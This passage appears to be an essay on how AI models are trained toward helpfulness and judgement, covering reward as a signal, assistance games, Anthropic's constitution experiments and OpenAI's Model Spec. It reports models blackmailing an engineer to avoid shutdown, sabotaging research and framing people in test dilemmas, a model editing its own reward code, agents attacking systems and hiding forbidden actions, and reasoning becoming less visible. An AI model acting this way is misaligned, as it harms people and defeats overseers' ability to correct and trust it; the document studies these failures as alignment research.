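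Supposing that the two assistants give the same reply to every message already excludes most of what people worry about. A score-trained assistant might recite the warning signs well but fail to adapt when the parent mentions that her first child died of meningitis. Its reply would then differ from the other assistant's. Mathematicians check whether a colleague understands a proof or has memorised it in much the same way, by asking another question. If both assistants would answer every further question identically, it is hard to say what understanding one has and the other lacks. In practice, tests can cover only some of the possible messages.

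Motives might still matter to her. If a friend sat up with her all night and she later learned that someone had paid the friend to do it, she might feel she had lost something, even though nothing the friend said or did had changed. In Anderson's terms, she had taken the friend's company as a sign of affection, when it may have been a job. Some parents might feel the same about a chatbot, while others would no more expect affection from it than from a leaflet. Those who do mind are objecting to having a chatbot instead of a friend. It isn't clear that the second assistant would be better for them, because it is uncertain whether any AI system cares about anyone, however it was trained.

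She has a more practical reason to ask about the people who run the assistant. One company may treat its score as a stand-in for the good the assistant does and keep checking whether higher-scoring versions help people more, while another may have stopped checking and release whichever version scores highest. Their assistants could give her the same reply tonight but very different replies after the next update.

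## Training for judgement without a reward that defines it

Developers can use a score to train a model without believing that the score defines helpfulness. A parent who praises a child for sharing a toy hopes the child will become generous, but doesn't think generosity consists of being praised. If a reward is a teaching tool of this kind, developers should judge it by the system it produces, and it doesn't have to match helpfulness exactly.

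In slides on reward in human psychology, de Font Reaulx separates two roles that theorists give to reward. It has to be simple enough to work as an innate learning signal, and also be something of basic value that the agent is trying to achieve. Sweetness fills the first role well, since it teaches children to eat fruit, but few adults would call it one of their basic goals in life.

### Reward as a signal

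The AI safety researcher Alex Turner made a similar distinction for machines in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. Turner argues that reward shapes the network in policy-gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO, but that we shouldn't assume the trained network will have reward as its goal.

If a model writes eight replies to the frightened parent and the calm one gets the highest mark, training strengthens whatever in the network produced that reply. The model doesn't need to see the mark for this to happen. Training might strengthen a habit of working out what the parent needs, or of guessing what a marker would like.

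When two kinds of reply earn the same reward, the starting model determines their odds relative to each other. The formula from the three-reply example multiplies each reply's probability by exp(r/β), so equal rewards leave those odds unchanged, however strong the optimisation. Suppose that in the starting model, 90% of the calm replies open with a note about what the parent needs, 10% open with a note about what the marker wants, and both kinds earn 1. After training, the split is still 90 to 10.

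Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it gets plenty of reward and reliably chooses reward over doing the task when it can have only one. If the task is eating pizza, a reward optimizer would give up the pizza to get the reward. Turner predicts that ordinary training won't produce agents whose main aim is reward.

Critics reply that this depends on the system and how it is trained. Some systems, such as the game-playing program AlphaZero, explicitly search for moves that lead to high predicted reward. A policy-gradient method could also produce a network that internally plans how to get reward, if such planning worked well across many training tasks. Turner had argued that reward-seeking would have trouble getting started because a system early in training has not yet learned anything about reward. That may be true of a simple robot, but a language model has been trained on text about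 reward before reinforcement learning begins. Turner now accepts this and thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect it to arise spontaneously.

The evidence on Turner's prediction is mixed. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 experiment, Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks it could game and then let it edit the code that computed its own reward. The model did so in well under 1% of trials, which fits the prediction, although it had never been trained to do so. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 fit the prediction less well, since METR judged that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. But an agent might study a scorer because it is pursuing the score itself, or because it treats the scorer as the best guide to what the task requires. Even if it writes "this will get more reward", it may only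 mean "this will go well". Turner's definition suggests that a better test would make the agent choose between the reward and the task.

None of this prevents reward hacking, which can happen even if maximizing reward isn't the model's goal. A designer who no longer treats the reward as the definition of the intended goal still needs another way to direct a system toward that goal.

### Leaving the goal unknown

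In an assistance game, the assistant treats the person's goal as unknown and learns about it from what the person does. Researchers have studied such games for over a decade, mostly with ten or fewer possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) studied them at a much larger scale in *AssistanceZero*.

The set-up has two players, a human H and an assistant R, who act in the same environment. At the start, chance picks a description of the goal, written θ (theta), from a set of possible ones. The human knows θ and the assistant doesn't. At each step both of them act, and both receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which depends on the situation s, the two actions and the hidden goal. They try to maximise

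J = E[ Σ γᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, aᴴₜ, aᴿₜ; θ) ]

which is the usual expected return, where E means the average over chance, including the choice of θ. The assistant can base its actions only on the history so far. It therefore has a reason to watch the human closely, and sometimes to ask.

Suppose someone writes that their daughter has a fever and asks where to go. There is a 70% chance that they are a new parent who needs the warning signs, and a 30% chance that they are a paediatric nurse who already knows the signs and wants to know which hospital is open. The right reply scores 1 and the wrong one −1. Asking a clarifying question first lowers the score by 0.2 because of the delay, but the assistant then gives the right reply.

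- Answering for the new parent is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4.
- Asking first is worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

So the assistant should ask, and it should go on asking until it is more than 90% sure who it is talking to. If the child is struggling to breathe and a delay costs 1, asking is worth 0 and the assistant should answer immediately. (A sensible nurse on a helpline would do both at once.)

Laidlaw and colleagues point out that RLHF gives a model little incentive to ask clarifying questions or hedge, because it trains the model to produce single replies that raters like. They also argue that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive, because the assistant's reward depends on the person's real goal and not on their opinion of the reply.

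Their own test used the building game Minecraft. A player has a house in mind, and the assistant has to help build it without seeing the plan. The grid has 1,100 positions and ten types of block, which allows more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A correct action earns 1 and an incorrect one loses 1. In the results below, the player is a simulation that imitates human play.

| Assistant | House completed | Builder's actions | Share of house built by assistant |
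|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, a standard algorithm | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best adjusted version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses are wrong and lose points, so PPO learns to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. A network predicts what the human will do next and what reward will follow, and a search like AlphaZero's uses those predictions to choose the assistant's next move.

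The assistant also helped real players, who needed significantly fewer actions with it than alone. They rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human and considerably more helpful than an assistant trained by imitation. In one case it built the walls too high, and after the player broke a single block, it removed the other extra blocks.

### The reward function inside the person

An assistance game replaces the reward function in the designer's code with one that the person is assumed to have and the assistant has to learn. A doctor who can't rank an accurate reply against a kind one has no such function to learn. A parent who works out what she wants partly by reading the reply may not have one either.

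In Minecraft, the training program took a house from a collection, showed it to the simulated builder but not to the assistant, and counted the correct blocks. For any given θ, this goal is fully verifiable. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that in programming θ could be a set of tests, and they hope to replace RLHF with assistance games in training language models. For tact, someone would have to supply a large collection of θs, each with a rule for scoring replies, and nobody knows how to write such a rule.

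The assistant also needs an accurate model of how people behave when they have a given goal. A parent who writes "I'm sure it's nothing" may want agreement, or may hope someone will contradict her. An assistant that misreads such remarks will grow more confident in the wrong goal as the conversation goes on.

Even so, keeping several goals seems useful when none of them is exactly right. The 0.2 and the 70% in the fever example are rough guesses, but the advice to ask would stay the same even if both were fairly far off.

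### Teaching the reasons

Another approach is to train the model on a description of the goal in ordinary language and the reasons behind it. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) presents a long document on the values and character the company wants Claude to have. Constitutional AI had used a short list of principles to compare replies, while the new document explains Anthropic's intentions and the reasons for them. Anthropic uses it throughout training but accepts that Claude won't always live up to it.

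In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether the reasons make a difference. Their problem was that older Claude models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. For instance, a model might resort to blackmail after learning that an engineer was having an affair and was about to shut it down. The main test averaged results from three such dilemmas, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases.

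The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in very similar traps, but this helped surprisingly little. They then had Claude write new examples with an extra instruction to think carefully about its role and be open about its uncertainty, and deleted that instruction before training. The AI in these examples also declined to misbehave, but it talked about its values while doing so.

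In a third set of examples, a person rather than the AI faces the dilemma and asks the AI for advice. For instance, the person could reach a reasonable goal by dodging oversight. Claude drafted each reply and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of the constitution.

| Training examples | Amount of text | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Declining in similar traps | 30 million tokens | 15% |
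| Declining in similar traps, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, more of it | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advising people on dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advising people, without the final rewrite | not stated | 19% |

A check on the AI's actions would give the second and third rows the same score, since the AI declined every time. The difference in results is good evidence for Turner's point that a score on behaviour leaves much of what the AI learns undetermined. Most of these experiments used imitation rather than rewards, but Kutasov and colleagues say they have used the same prompts in reinforcement learning with similar effects.

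They then ran an automated audit for misbehaviour in a wide range of other situations. Training on cases like the test had raised the test score without reducing misbehaviour in the audit. Training on the advice examples improved both results. Anthropic had used the trap-like cases to train two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Opus 4.5. Training on the test can therefore be worse than not training on it, because it hides a fault that developers would otherwise have seen.

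The model may have misbehaved originally because its safety training had covered ordinary chats and almost no situations in which it used tools. In an unfamiliar situation, the model seems to fall back on what it absorbed from the internet, including a lot of science fiction about treacherous machines. It behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues therefore trained models on invented documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, many of them no more dramatic than a difficult conversation. With enough of this material, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness.

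This is a little like how McDowell thinks people learn kindness, from examples and talk about reasons. But the experiment is weaker evidence about judgement than it may seem. Almost anyone could recognise blackmail as a gross wrong, and a program can probably detect most of it, but the test didn't measure the small differences that tact depends on. The method also still needed a judge. Claude decided how the advice should be rewritten, using its own reading of the constitution, and without that step the misbehaviour rate was 19%. Kutasov and colleagues don't think these methods would stop a model from learning to hack rewards in tasks that encourage it, and they also want rewards that agree with the constitution.

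### Where instructions run out

OpenAI moved in a similar direction in October 2026 when it revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. It did so because more capable models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new Spec puts five values first: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following the relevant social and professional norms. OpenAI also dropped most of its detailed rules on style.

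A program can't check for a value such as care. Only a reader who already understands a frightened parent could apply "the relevant norms" or "mention death only when it is appropriate". OpenAI seems to be relying on the model to have that understanding.

The hardest question for such a reader is how far to go beyond what someone asked for. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that warns against following instructions only literally and against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". In one example, a user is about to send an angry email. The model may point out that the user could regret it, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as the user's actual decision.

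In the assistance game above, by contrast, an assistant that is 95% sure of the person's goal acts on it. If θ describes what the user would want after calming down, the game would favour quietly not sending the email. Under the Spec, the assistant sends the email if the user still insists, because it matters who decides as well as what happens. A designer could add a penalty for overriding people to the shared reward, but would then have to specify its size.

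Mowshowitz thinks that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach what to do in difficult cases. That is a serious fault if people and models learn such concepts mainly from examples. He also regrets that OpenAI treated its old guidance on kindness and loving humanity as a matter of style. In his view, the Spec still consists of principles and rules of action, while Anthropic's constitution emphasises character and virtue.

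Neither document shows that the training works. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. The company is exploring new ways to teach the values and hasn't yet published the results.

### How far the lessons carry

Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, gave a less hopeful assessment. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

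Some of Kutasov and colleagues' own results support the same conclusion. Years of training on harmless chat hadn't prepared Claude for situations with tools. After learning the constitution, their models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and this gap remained in Opus 4.5. Anthropic has used the new methods on every model released since then, but Lindsey lists recent cases in which Claude and other AIs attacked real people's computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

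Results from automated research are more encouraging. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to train away ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

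These findings can be reconciled because they involve different degrees of generalization. Chen and colleagues chose faults that already had good public tests, then checked for the same faults in new settings. A model that learns not to flatter people on one test has to generalize only a little to flatter them less on another. Going from advice about copyright disputes to not blackmailing an engineer requires much broader generalization. It worked in that case, but nobody can yet predict which lessons will generalize. That is a practical problem for anyone who wants to train a model on a few thousand good conversations and rely on its judgement in all others.

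It is also getting harder to tell whether a model has learned the reasons or only learned to write them. The "reasoning" in Kutasov and colleagues' examples was the explanation the AI gave the reader. Lindsey reports that a recent model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing down how, so its written explanations may reveal less about what drives its behaviour.

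### From mathematics to tact

If judgement carries over from one kind of task to another, developers might improve a model's judgement somewhat just by training it on tasks that a program can check. For example, a model that becomes better at mathematics might also become better at thinking through what a parent needs.

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) reports the clearest test of this. The researchers examined more than 20 open models that did well on mathematics and found that only some had also improved in other areas. To find out why, they trained models on mathematics questions alone, some by reinforcement learning and others by imitating worked solutions. Only the improvements from reinforcement learning carried over well to other subjects.

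A likely explanation is that reinforcement learning shifts the probabilities of answers the model already tends to give, so it disturbs the model's other abilities less than imitation does. Imitation pulls the model towards someone else's way of writing, including on questions where the model's own was better.

The other subjects included science questions, programming, planning and logic, along with tasks that need little reasoning, such as answering questions in a conversation and following instructions. No person judged whether replies in the last two were considerate or well written, although these tasks sound close to helpfulness. The conversation test compares answers with stored ones, and the instruction test uses a program to check requirements such as length. The study therefore shows that training on one kind of verifiable task can improve others, but not how it affects tasks that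 depend on human judgement.

Other evidence on judged tasks is less favourable. R1-Zero's skill at mathematics didn't make its reasoning readable, and DeepSeek still used a preference model for helpfulness. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* started from the observation that training with verifiers carries over only weakly to open-ended requests such as essay outlines and meal plans. METR's maintainers rejected many AI patches that passed the tests, although the models had probably been trained heavily on code.

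Skills learned on verifiable tasks are more likely to carry over to some parts of the fever reply than to others. Working out that a rash and a stiff neck together call for urgent care takes the same step-by-step thinking as a word problem, and a conclusion can be wrong in much the same way. Choosing whether to mention meningitis to a mother who has lost a child to it depends on consideration for her, and a mathematics verifier scores a curt proof the same as a considerate one. To test how much carries over, researchers could train a model on verifiable tasks alone and ask parents and paediatricians to compare its replies with the starting model's, without telling them which was which.
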